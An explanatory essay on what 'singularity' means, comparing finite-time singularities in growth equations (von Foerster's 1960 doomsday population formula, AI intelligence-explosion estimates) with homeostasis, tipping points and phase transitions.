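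Essential singularities belong to complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Complex numbers fill a plane, whereas ordinary numbers lie along a line, so there are many directions from which to approach a point. Near a pole, the function grows without limit from every direction. Near an *essential singularity* it has no limit, finite or infinite, and multiplying by a power cannot give it one. The textbook example is exp(1/z), the number 2.718… raised to the power 1/z, at z = 0. As z approaches 0 through positive numbers, the function grows without limit, reaching about 22,000 at z = 0.1. Through negative numbers it shrinks towards zero, and is about 0.00005 at z = −0.1. Along the line at right angles to these, its value circles zero endlessly at a distance of 1. The French mathematician Émile Picard proved that in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small,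 a function takes every complex value infinitely often, with at most one exception.

Ulam probably had the technical term somewhere in mind, but was using it as a turn of speech and not making a technical claim. An essential singularity would be a better image for an unknowable future than a pole, near which a function behaves predictably, and Ulam was writing for mathematicians who knew the term. But history approaches a date from one side only. As t rises towards 1, exp(1/(1−t)) climbs to infinity, as a function with a pole might, only faster. The behavior that makes the singularity essential appears only when t approaches 1 from other directions, which time does not have. Ulam also names no quantity that could be a function of anything, and "essential" is an ordinary word for "fundamental".

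### One family of equations

Steady acceleration can end in a singularity or go on for ever. The difference depends on how the growth rate responds to the size already reached, and one family of equations covers the main cases:

dx/dt = x^(1+e), with x = 1 when t = 0.

Here x is the growing quantity, t is time and dx/dt is the speed at which x grows. The letter e is a fixed number we choose, not the usual constant (2.718…). Dividing both sides by x shows that the growth rate, or growth per unit of x, is x^e. As x grows, this rate rises if e is positive, stays constant if e is zero (as with compound interest) and falls if e is negative.

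When e is not zero, the solution is x = (1 − et)^(−1/e). For e = 1, this is 1/(1−t), the pole described above. For e = 0.1, x becomes infinite at t = 10, when the bracket reaches zero. For e = −0.5, the solution is (1 + t/2)², so x grows as a power of time. When e = 0, growth is exponential and x is finite at every date.

| Time | x if e = −0.5 | x if e = 0 | x if e = 0.1 | x if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
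| 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 | infinite |
| 5 | 12 | 148 | 1,024 | no value |
| 9 | 30 | 8,103 | 10 billion | no value |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | infinite | no value |
| 20 | 121 | 485 million | no value | no value |

The sign of e determines whether x becomes infinite, because it determines whether doubling times shrink, stay the same or grow. With e = 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. With e = 0.1, each doubling takes about 93 per cent as long as the one before, and infinitely many fit into 10 units. With e = 0, every doubling takes 0.69 units, and with e = −0.5, each takes 41 per cent longer than the last. In these last two cases x never becomes infinite, because an endless series of equal or lengthening intervals has no finite total.

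In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes Yudkowsky's version of the speed explosion, which is the case e = 1. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and machines equal to humans start doing the work. Two years later they are twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. This fits Hutter's definition of a singularity as infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time. He also asks whether anyone could notice the explosion from the inside if everything sped up uniformly. By the machines' own clock, each doubling still takes two years, so they would see ordinary exponential growth, and speed would become infinite only in human time.

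Faster-than-exponential growth does not always reach infinity at a finite date. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives an example in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of x. The doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a series whose sum has no limit. The quantity soon becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date. An upward bend on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line, therefore does not establish a finite-time singularity.

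The sign of e is also hard to measure when e is small. At t = 10, x has grown to about 13,800 if e is −0.01, 22,000 if e is 0, and 37,700 if e is 0.01. Only the curve with e = 0.01 ever becomes infinite, at t = 100, but after growing more than ten-thousandfold, all three are still within a factor of three of each other. In real data, an error in the starting rate could easily produce a gap of that size.

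### The population equation of 1960

The best-known finite-time singularity in human affairs concerned population, not machines. On 4 November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of feedback and control), and two of his students published an article in *Science* that gave a date for the end of the world. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, began with the usual view that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for limited resources, and their numbers level off. They argued that people, however, can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population is like a single player in a game against nature. In that case, more people might make a better coalition, and the growth rate would rise with the population.

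They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 per cent. Apart from the units, this is the equation above with e at about 1.01, which makes it almost exactly a pole. The decimal part of 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and 13 November was a Friday in 2026 and also von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so naming a day was showmanship.

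Under this formula, the doubling time is always about half the time left. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, but its general equation gives 0.50.) In 1960 that meant 33 years. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. Von Foerster and his students claimed that Napoleon, with the evidence available in his day, could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300. They also ran it backwards and found that the first human being, alone in the world, must have lived about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

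The formula's values are easy to compare with the United Nations' estimates:

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

For three decades the formula predicted too few people. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date, while Último Segundo's *Estudo de 1960 previu o fim do mundo em 13 de novembro* (2026) reports that it was below the prediction from about 1993. The predicted and actual populations were so close in those years that the choice of population estimate determines which was higher.

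The law had failed much earlier. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2 per cent a year, when the formula gave only about 1.5 per cent. The real rate then fell, while the formula's rate passed 2 per cent in 1977 and reached nearly 3 per cent by 1993, about double the real rate. This didn't show in the total population because it had started above the curve and had pulled further ahead in the years of fastest growth. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted by Último Segundo, says von Foerster's analysis became right just as it stopped being valid.

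The prediction failed because its authors had misread what drove the acceleration. The demographer Dean Spears explains, in the same report, that the boom came less from births than from falling mortality, especially among children. Death rates cannot keep falling at the same pace for ever. Families also began to have fewer children, and according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly under half what it was in 1960. No one could have predicted this from the curve, which summarised two thousand years in which survival had generally improved and birth rates had stayed high.

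The predicted date has now passed, and the world has around 8.3 billion people, the figure given a month earlier in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). Even commentators found the infinity hard to take literally. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Weltuntergang am 13. November?* reported that von Foerster had expected more than 25 billion people by now, but his formula gives about that many for 2020. It gives two trillion for the middle of October 2026 and no number for the predicted date itself.

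The formula has the population doubling within nine months by May 2025, which the length of pregnancy rules out. By the same formula, everyone would still have had a square metre of land until about eleven hours before the population became infinite, although the article famously said that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death". The formula was therefore certain to fail well before it reached infinity, and anyone could have known this in 1960 without data on birth control or child mortality.

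Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, identify a more general fault. They derive a law of the same form by assuming that growth depends on the number of pairs of people, which is roughly proportional to N². In a discrete model, where births come in separate steps, such growth never becomes infinite at a finite date. The infinity appears only when the modeller shrinks the steps to zero. For example, if e = 1 and x is updated only every tenth of a unit of time, x has reached only about 6 at t = 1, where the smooth equation has no value. It then grows very fast but stays finite at every step. People, factories and computer programs all take some time to produce their successors, so the objection applies to every finite-time singularity proposed for them.

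Bellina and colleagues also fit the pace of "milestones" in cosmic and human history, from the formation of the Milky Way to the arrival of democracy, and get hyperbolas that end in 2027 and 2029. These dates are close to von Foerster's, but they argue that the processes are different, because the human population itself follows a hyperbola, while for milestones only the rate of arrival does. They add that their fits cannot support long-range predictions, because the smooth and discrete models increasingly diverge as the end date approaches. The choice of milestones is also a problem, and Hutter warns readers to beware of data selection in similar plots by Kurzweil.

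It is uncertain how seriously von Foerster meant this. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, describes the article as something of a sensation in newspapers around the world. When mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call it ridiculous, the authors defended their mathematics, according to SciTechDaily, and textbooks kept citing the equation into the 1980s. But Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and says it was tongue-in-cheek. On Rocha's account, the point was that extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves, and that people should act before they reached the planet's limits.

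The article's last page supports this by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. The birth rate has since fallen by about that much without any such mechanism, though the population is still growing because death rates have fallen too. SSC Podcast (2019), the audio version of an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes this history as a cancelled singularity, which is fair if "singularity" means a date in an equation.

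### Growth explosions in economics

In their work on artificial intelligence and economic growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a similar distinction for output, between two types of growth explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If machines could do all the work of producing goods, and technology kept improving at a steady exponential rate, the result would be Type I. If machines also did all the research, so that better technology sped up the search for better technology, the result could be Type II. The three economists also stress that a few essential tasks that resist automation could prevent either type, which is the same bottleneck Thorstad describes.

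An explosion can also come from a feedback loop between factors that would not explode separately. Kendiukhov cites a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer in which people produce ideas and ideas allow more people to live. Each factor may have diminishing returns when the other is fixed, but when both grow, their combined effect can push e above zero. Kendiukhov adds that such models were never popular with economists, partly because the evidence was thin and partly because the models leave no room for returns that diminish overall.

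William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, devised tests for whether an economic singularity was approaching. According to Kendiukhov, the results mostly suggested that it was not near. However, Nordhaus used the term for a large acceleration of growth, whether or not growth would reach infinity at a definite date. His tests therefore provide evidence about acceleration in general and cannot distinguish Type I from Type II.

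Nordhaus examined, among other things, whether buyers spend a growing share of their money on information goods as these get cheaper. The Australian economist John Quiggin bases his argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026) on the same point. He asks about the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is exactly 1, cheaper computing leaves total spending on it unchanged. If it is above 1, computing takes a growing share of the economy, and if it is below 1, a shrinking one. Quiggin says the elasticity has been so close to 1 for decades that the share has stayed broadly constant.

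Fast progress in one sector does not speed up an economy much if the rest barely moves. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, which his post reprints, Quiggin wrote that the book had taken six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as a book would have taken in his great-grandfather's time. In November 2026, he found it slightly more plausible that AI would transform some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave others largely alone than that it would take over the economy, though he said no one could be sure.

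Even an elasticity above 1 would not by itself make output infinite. Suppose computing grows by 40 per cent a year and everything else by 2 per cent. When computing is a twentieth of the economy, the whole economy grows by about 4 per cent. As computing's share approaches 100 per cent, overall growth rises towards 40 per cent but no further. The economy would then double about every two years, which is astonishingly fast but still exponential. For output to become infinite by a finite date, computing's own progress would have to speed up as well.

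### Would AI research pass the test?

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what happens once AI systems do all the research that improves AI. They argue that if doubling the research input more than doubles the output, each doubling comes sooner than the last. Their preferred estimate for AI software is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive input, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

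These figures translate roughly into the family of equations above. Let x be all the research done so far, and suppose that software efficiency, and with it the amount of new research per year, grows as x^1.2. Then e is 0.2, and the smooth equation has a finite-time singularity. But the range of 0.4 to 3.6 puts e anywhere between −0.6 and 2.6, so even its sign is uncertain. Davidson and colleagues accordingly give only about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone would sustain acceleration. They raise this to about 75 per cent if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90 per cent if AI and robots build the chips as well. All three estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

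They do not expect anything to become infinite. They estimate that software could improve by a factor of about 10^13 before reaching effective physical limits. With e = 0.2, the equation reaches that factor 99.3 per cent of the way to the date when it becomes infinite. That date can therefore be a good estimate of when growth would reach those limits, if the law held until then. This is doubtful because training a new leading model takes about three months and building a chip factory takes years. Growth would probably fall behind the law once the predicted doubling times became shorter than these delays, unless the delays shrank too.

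Davidson and colleagues also say that an "intelligence explosion", as they use the term, does not require acceleration. Replacing human researchers with AI might make progress much faster in a single step, after which it could continue at the new pace. So the people who have worked hardest on measuring this feedback don't need anything to become infinite, and they mostly don't use the word "singularity" either.

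### Walsh's objection, and what a date is worth

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, complains in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that the technological singularity is not a mathematical one, since many advocates argue only for exponential growth. He calls this a quibble, but he is right about most people who use the term. Neither Kurzweil's version nor Vinge's requires anything to become infinite.

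The usual reply is that the infinity marks the point where the model fails and something else must take over, and shouldn't be taken literally. Many physicists treat the infinite density that general relativity predicts inside a black hole in much the same way. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". Hutter agrees that physics probably rules out a strict singularity, but adds that computers are so far from the physical limits that converting the planet into the best possible computer would reasonably approximate one.

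This is a good defence of a hyperbolic model, but it doesn't help anyone whose model is exponential. An exponential equation has no date at which it breaks down. Some physical limit will stop any real exponential process, but neither the limit nor its date can be derived from the equation alone. The reply therefore defends von Foerster against Walsh's objection, but not the advocates Walsh was complaining about.

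The reply needs a correction even for a hyperbolic model. Population growth began to slow gently in the 1960s, some sixty years before the date in the formula. At most, the infinity implied that the law would have to stop holding by about the mid-2020s. The equation does not predict what happens after the law fails, or whether people will find it dramatic.

Kendiukhov defines a *weak* singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a *strong* one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in finite time. In his model, AI grows exponentially while humans design it, and hyperbolically once it is good enough to design itself. In his illustrative example, processors double in performance every 18 months and humans start a hundred times ahead. Machines catch up after about ten years, and their intelligence becomes infinite a little over two years later. The infinity comes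 entirely from his assumption that, once AI designs itself, its growth rate rises in proportion to its intelligence. He admits that the earlier exponential trend cannot show whether this is true.

He prefers the strong definition because it avoids arguments about thresholds. If intelligence becomes infinite, it passes every level that anyone might have called superintelligent. This is a real advantage, but growth doesn't have to reach infinity to provide it. Suppose that some ability doubles in the first year. If growth is exponential, the ability is a thousand times greater after ten years and a million times greater after twenty, so people who choose these two thresholds for "superhuman" will name dates a decade apart. With e = 1, the ability would become infinite at two years, passing the thousandfold mark about eighteen hours before that and the millionfold mark about a minute before.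 The disagreement about thresholds then no longer matters, and the singularity has a single date that doesn't depend on anyone's definition of intelligence.

The advantage shrinks as e gets smaller. If e is 0.1, the same thresholds come after roughly seven and a half years and eleven years, and the end after fifteen. Whether a quantity becomes infinite also depends on the scale used to measure it. Measuring the logarithm of x turns exponential growth into a straight line, but a finite-time singularity still happens at the same time, since the logarithm of an infinite quantity is also infinite. On a scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions that a system answers correctly, nothing can become infinite.

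This sense separates growth that could continue forever under its own law from growth that could not. It does not separate Vinge's two futures, because a population, an economy or a stock of computers could in principle follow a hyperbola whether or not any mind surpassed the human one. Anyone who uses "singularity" this way has to name a quantity, propose a law for it and defend the claim that e is greater than zero. Von Foerster and his students did this, so demographers could later say when their prediction went wrong and by how much.

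## How does it differ from homeostasis, a tipping point and a change of state?

The "peoplo-stat" that von Foerster and his students called for would have held the human population constant by homeostasis, the first word on Hamilton's list. The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in 1926 and brought it to general readers in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932). He used it for the steady conditions inside a living body, such as its temperature and the amounts of water, salt and sugar in its blood. He rejected "equilibrium" because chemists and physicists already used it for simple closed systems in which known forces balance, whereas a body stays steady only through the constant work of nerves, glands, heart and lungs. He also stressed that these conditions still vary within limits.

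Blood sugar is an example of homeostasis. After an overnight fast, a healthy adult has roughly 70 to 100 milligrams of glucose per 100 millilitres of blood. After a meal, the level may rise to 130 or 140. The pancreas then releases insulin, which makes muscles take up glucose and the liver store it, and the level returns to where it started within two or three hours. If the level falls too low, the pancreas releases another hormone, glucagon, which makes the liver release some of its stored glucose.

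The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby extended the idea to machines. In 1948 he finished the "homeostat", four connected boxes, each with a pivoting magnet whose position affected the current to the other boxes. When a magnet swung too far from the middle of its range, a switch in its box changed the wiring to another of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random, and kept changing it until the magnets settled. The four boxes had 390,625 possible combinations of settings. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby argued that animals adapt in much the same way, by changing what they do until the quantities their survival depends on return to safe limits.

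The homeostat changed its own wiring, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would, but it stopped as soon as its magnets were back within limits. Good's machine would have no such stopping point, and each redesign would make the next one easier.

Homeostasis is therefore the opposite of a singularity, but it could follow one. After Vinge's singularity, superhuman minds might keep human affairs steadier than people ever managed to.

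### Loops that amplify a difference

The singularity more closely resembles the opposite kind of loop, in which a small change grows. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, complained that researchers had studied thermostats, body temperature and automatic steering while neglecting systems that amplify small differences. He called the study of such systems "the second cybernetics". In one of his examples, water collects in a crack in a rock, freezes and widens the crack, which then collects more water. In time there is enough water for small organisms, then enough dead matter for a tree, whose roots widen the crack further.

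Maruyama's best example is a city on a plain that is equally fertile everywhere. One farmer happens to settle somewhere, others follow, and one of them opens a tool shop. The shop becomes a meeting place, somebody starts selling food next to it, and eventually there is a city. A historian looking for a geographical reason for the city's location would find none, because the first farmer could have chosen any other spot. He concluded that similar conditions can produce very different results, even in a world without chance, if a loop amplifies the small differences between them.

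He published this two years before Good's paper. Some of his loops involve people changing themselves. In one, people who live in a clean environment lose their resistance to typhoid, so they must make the environment cleaner, which lowers their resistance further. He also argued that people are responsible for their own evolution because they create the culture that shapes it.

But "deviation-amplifying loop" covers far more than a singularity. Maruyama counts compound interest as one, though it produces only exponential growth. His term specifies the direction of the feedback but leaves open whether the growth rate rises, stays constant or falls.

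His loops also don't always continue indefinitely. In one case, which he takes from the geneticist Sewall Wright, chance pushes a population in some direction and inbreeding amplifies the change for a while. Interbreeding then holds the population at a new point until chance pushes it again. Later scientists used the term "tipping point" for this pattern, in which a stable population changes quickly and then becomes stable somewhere else.

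### From neighbourhoods to ice sheets

The term "tipping point" comes from the study of racial segregation in American cities. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) attributes the first scholarly work on tipping points to the political scientist Morton Grodzins, who wrote about them in 1957, and the economist Thomas Schelling, who modelled them in 1971. They proposed that once the non-white share of a neighbourhood passed some threshold, the remaining white residents would leave, until nearly everyone there was black.

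Suppose ten white families live on a street with one empty house. The least tolerant family will leave once one black family has moved in, the next once there are two, and so on up to ten. A black family buys the empty house. The first white family leaves and another black family buys its house, so the second white family leaves too, and eventually all ten are gone. If the second family had been willing to stay until there were three black families, the process would have stopped after one departure. Real neighbourhoods change less predictably, and Kopp and colleagues note that later evidence has put the model itself in dispute.

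The journalist Malcolm Gladwell made the phrase "tipping point" famous with his book *The Tipping Point* (2000). The environmental news site Grist reports that he took it from epidemiology, where it meant the moment a virus starts to spread explosively. The climate scientist James Hansen used it in a 2005 lecture to warn about global warming. In 2008 another climate scientist, Timothy Lenton, and several co-authors formally defined a tipping point as a critical value of a controlling quantity, beyond which a tiny further push causes a significant change in the system within a finite time. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) restates this definition. More than 2,200 scientific papers now use the term.

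The current definition of a tipping point comes from the Global Tipping Points reports, which Lenton leads at the University of Exeter. In *Key concepts*, Lenton, Abrams and colleagues (2023) say that a tipping point occurs when change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating beyond a threshold, with "substantial, widespread, frequently abrupt and often irreversible impact". The 2025 edition, as quoted by Börner and Dijkstra (2026) in *To tip or not to tip*, keeps the core of this definition, self-perpetuating change beyond a threshold.

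*Self-perpetuating* means the change continues even if whatever started it stops. *Abrupt* means fast compared with the pressure causing the change, and *irreversible* means difficult or impossible to undo. The words "frequently" and "often" make abruptness and irreversibility optional, so a tipping point may lead to slow or reversible change.

Greenland's ice sheet has the parts a tipping point requires. As its surface melts, it sinks into warmer air, so it melts more. Past some level of warming, this loop would continue without further warming, and the eventual loss of the ice would raise sea level by about seven metres. The loop has to be strong, because in most systems negative feedback outweighs positive feedback. Lenton and colleagues compare such a loop to the spread of a virus that each infected person passes to four others. They add that self-perpetuating change always reaches a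 limit, as an epidemic does when most people have caught the disease.

The University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* says warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point, at about 1.4 °C of warming.

### An equation with two stable states

A short equation has most of these features:

dx/dt = r + x − x³.

Here x is the state of the system and r is the outside pressure on it. The term x is positive feedback, which pushes the state further from zero. The term −x³ is negative feedback, which is weaker than the positive feedback when x is small and stronger when x is large.

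The system is at rest wherever the right-hand side is zero. When r is 0, that happens at −1, 0 and 1. The two outer points are stable, so a system near one of them returns to it. The middle point is unstable, so the smallest nudge sends the system away to one side or the other. The table shows what happens as r rises.

| r | Lower stable state | Balance point | Upper stable state | Time for a small disturbance of the lower state to halve |
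|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 1.09 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 1.15 | 3.7 |
| 0.39 | none | none | 1.16 | not applicable |

Suppose the system starts in the lower state and r rises slowly. At first x hardly moves. When r reaches about 0.385 (exactly 2/(3√3)), the lower state and the balance point meet at x ≈ −0.58 and both disappear. Then x climbs to the upper state, the only one left. Mathematicians call this a *fold bifurcation*, and Börner and Dijkstra describe it as the standard picture of a tipping point.

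Lowering r slightly doesn't undo the change. At 0.38 the lower state exists again, but the system is at 1.15, on the far side of the balance point, and stays there. It is still in the upper state when r returns to 0, and falls only when r drops below −0.385, where the upper state disappears. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. Similarly, Lenton and colleagues say that if Greenland lost its ice, the climate would have to become colder than it was in preindustrial times for the ice to return.

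The change may also come long after the system crosses the threshold. With r held at 0.39, x takes about thirty units of time to rise from −1 to 1, and it spends most of that time moving slowly past −0.58. If somebody lowers r to 0.3 before x has passed −0.34, the system returns to the lower state. Börner and Dijkstra make the same point about the climate, which can tip long after crossing a threshold, or not at all if it stays past the threshold only briefly.

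The last column of the table shows why scientists hope to predict tipping. As the lower state becomes less stable, the system takes longer to recover from small disturbances, an effect called *critical slowing down*. Here recovery is about ten times slower at r = 0.38 than at r = 0. The nudge needed to tip the system also shrinks, from 1 to about 0.11, so a chance disturbance often tips a real system before it reaches the threshold.

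A small change to the equation connects tipping points to mathematical singularities. The equation dx/dt = r + x² has a stable state and a balance point when r is below 0, and the two meet and disappear when r reaches 0. There is no negative feedback at higher values of x, so the system has no other stable state to move to. If r is 1 and x starts at 0, x becomes infinite at t = 1.57. This system therefore has both a tipping point, which is the value of r above which x grows without limit from every starting point, and a finite-time singularity, which is the time at which the equation breaks down.

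Whether the first of these is a tipping point depends on the definition. The 2023 definition seems to allow it, since the change is self-perpetuating beyond a threshold. A later report from Global Tipping Points requires a qualitative change "to an alternative stable state", and there is no such state here.

### What freezing water adds

A tipping point is a threshold, while a change of state is what happens to the system. Lenton and colleagues distinguish a tipping point in this way from a regime shift and a critical transition, two terms that scientists often use interchangeably. A change of state doesn't need a tipping point. Freezing, for example, doesn't sustain itself. To freeze a gram of water that is already at 0 °C, a freezer must remove about 334 joules of heat, as much as it must remove to cool the same gram from 80 °C to 0 °C. If the freezer stops partway, the freezing stops too,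 and ice and water remain together in the tray.

A change of state can happen with or without tipping. Small droplets of very pure water, for example, can stay liquid to nearly −40 °C, because ice needs something to form around. A speck of dust or a crystal of ice then starts the freezing, which spreads by itself. The liquid is like the lower state in the equation when r is just below the threshold, and the speck or crystal is the nudge.

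Whether people can describe an end state in advance depends partly on what they have already seen. Anyone who puts a tray of water in a freezer knows from experience that it will turn to ice, which seems to distinguish freezing sharply from a singularity. The king of Siam lacked that experience in a story told by the philosopher John Locke. A Dutch ambassador told the king that water in the Netherlands sometimes grew so hard in winter that it would bear an elephant. The king replied that he had believed the ambassador's other strange tales, but now he was sure that he was lying. He had no way to foresee ice, though the water in Siam was the same as in Amsterdam.

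Physicists also define a phase transition as a mathematical singularity, a point where the formula for the energy available in the material stops behaving regularly. Iron, for example, loses its magnetism at about 770 °C, and as it cools towards that temperature from above, its response to a weak magnetic field grows without limit. Strictly, this happens only in an infinitely large piece of iron, and in a real piece the response becomes very large but stays finite. Calling a change of state a singularity is therefore sound physics, but it implies nothing about technology or intelligence.

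### Where the singularity is different

Many tipping points lead to a state that people have seen before. Global Tipping Points reports that murky shallow lakes in the Norfolk Broads, in eastern England, turned clear again when farmers and sewage works let less phosphorus into them. On the Pacific coast of North America, kelp forests recovered abruptly after sea otters returned and ate the urchins that had been eating the kelp. Ecologists knew both states of each system and could say which one they hoped for.

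The term "singularity" does not describe what comes afterwards. That is much of what Vinge means by it. In the strict mathematical sense, the equation has no value at the singularity. A forecaster who says that society is approaching a tipping point can fairly be asked what it will tip into, but one who predicts a singularity can answer that nobody knows.

This contrast has limits, because people can't always describe the state on the other side of a tipping point either. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) questions whether scientists can detect critical slowing down in observations of complex systems such as the ocean, and whether detecting it would tell them what happens next. A real intelligence explosion also wouldn't go on for ever. If Davidson and colleagues are right that software has effective physical limits, the explosion would end in a new stable state, and a mathematician looking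 back might then see it as just a very large tipping event.

The second difference is in speed. In the first equation, with r at 0.39, x moves slowly past −0.58, accelerates until it reaches 0.58, and then slows to a stop. Acceleration is a temporary stage in this process, and some systems tip too slowly for anyone to notice. Most accounts of a singularity make acceleration the main feature, and in hyperbolic growth it never ends. However, someone who saw only the middle of the climb in the first equation could not tell from the curve which kind of process it was.

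The expected signs differ too. People look for a tipping point by checking whether a system has become slower to recover from shocks, and for a singularity by checking whether growth rates are rising. A society might show both signs at once, but neither is evidence for the other.

*Rate-induced tipping* is especially close to an older sense of "singularity". It happens when pressure on a system builds up faster than the negative feedback can respond, although the same pressure would be harmless if it built up slowly. Lenton and colleagues give the example of a power grid, whose operators switch on more power stations as demand grows. If demand rises faster than they expect, there can be a blackout, even if the same rise would have caused no trouble over a longer time. Stiegler's singularity, in which technology changes too quickly for people to keep up, is much the same idea applied to society.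 "Rate-induced tipping" would be a more precise term for that sense.

An intelligence explosion also has a tipping point. Yudkowsky's chain reaction dies out if each improvement sets off slightly fewer than one further improvement on average, and grows if each sets off slightly more than one, just as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. "Tipping point" is a better name for that threshold than "singularity", because the threshold comes at the start of the process, when the system is not yet changing quickly.

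The older terms still don't distinguish between Vinge's two futures, one with immensely powerful computers but no superhuman minds, and the other with superhuman minds in charge. In the first, society could pass a tipping point, for instance when so many firms had automated that the rest had to follow, and it would also have changed its state. Both terms fit the second future equally well. A speaker can say "a tipping point into rule by superhuman minds", but the last four words make the distinction. "Singularity" in Vinge's sense already includes their meaning. When "singularity" means accelerating change, it doesn't, and "tipping point" works just as well.

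### Maxwell's singular points

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell used the word "singular" for something close to a tipping point more than a century before Vinge. In February 1873 he read a Cambridge discussion club an essay on whether the progress of physics favoured determinism over free will. He used the term "singular points" for situations in which a cause too small to measure has an enormous effect. His examples include a rock loosened by frost on a mountainside, the spark that sets fire to a forest, the little word that starts a war, and the spore that blights a potato crop. He thought that the higher a being's rank, the more singular points it has, and that all great human achievements depend on making use of them.

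The balance point in the equation above has this property. With r at 0, a system that starts at 0.001 ends at 1, while one that starts at −0.001 ends at −1. Maxwell concluded that near such a point, we cannot usefully predict the future from approximate knowledge of the present. He hoped that physicists would study "singularities and instabilities" more, and that this would weaken their prejudice in favour of determinism.

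Maxwell, like Vinge, connected singularities with the failure of prediction, but for a different reason. Maxwell's observer may know that the rock will fall into one valley or the other, but would need a more precise measurement to predict which. Vinge's observer isn't intelligent enough to follow what is happening, so a better instrument wouldn't help.

The two uses of the word came together again in the twentieth century. Börner and Dijkstra recall the *catastrophe theory* of the French mathematician René Thom, which became popular about fifty years ago and explained sudden changes as singularities where a controlling quantity reaches a critical value. The fold in the first equation is one such singularity. When r is 0, raising it by 0.001 moves the lower state by only 0.0005. At r = 0.38, the same increase moves it about ten times as far, and the ratio grows without limit as r approaches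 the threshold. The state's sensitivity to pressure therefore becomes infinite at a tipping point, although the state itself stays finite.

Hamilton described the growth of Google and Wikipedia as a "(technically catastrophic) state-change", and the word "technically" suggests catastrophe theory. An encyclopedia with few readers attracts few writers and may stay small for years, until it has enough of both to grow by itself. Such an event can reasonably be called a small singularity in Thom's sense, though not in Vinge's.

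Scientists applied catastrophe theory to biology, economics, psychology and linguistics, but within a few years critics objected that these applications had little justification and predicted little. Börner and Dijkstra warn that the same could happen to the theory of tipping points.

### Is "tipping point" any clearer?

Kopp and colleagues think the term "tipping point" already covers too much. Their examples of how researchers have used it include the collapse of an ocean current, the death of the Amazon rainforest, a loss of social cohesion, falling prices for clean energy and a reduction in food waste. They doubt that anyone can learn much about all of these from a single idea. Even in climate science, where the term seems most at home, the features it implies don't always occur together. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible and amplifies itself, but is not abrupt on a human timescale.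 The loss of summer sea ice in the Arctic, the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, now seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, since the area of ice shrinks in proportion to the warming.

They also object to the word "point", which implies a definite threshold. A review they cite puts the threshold for the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northwards, somewhere between 1.4 °C and 8 °C of warming. In some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with the same emissions. These findings make it hard to name a single threshold temperature, but they are less of a problem for the theory of tipping, which allows for a chance disturbance to tip a weakened system.

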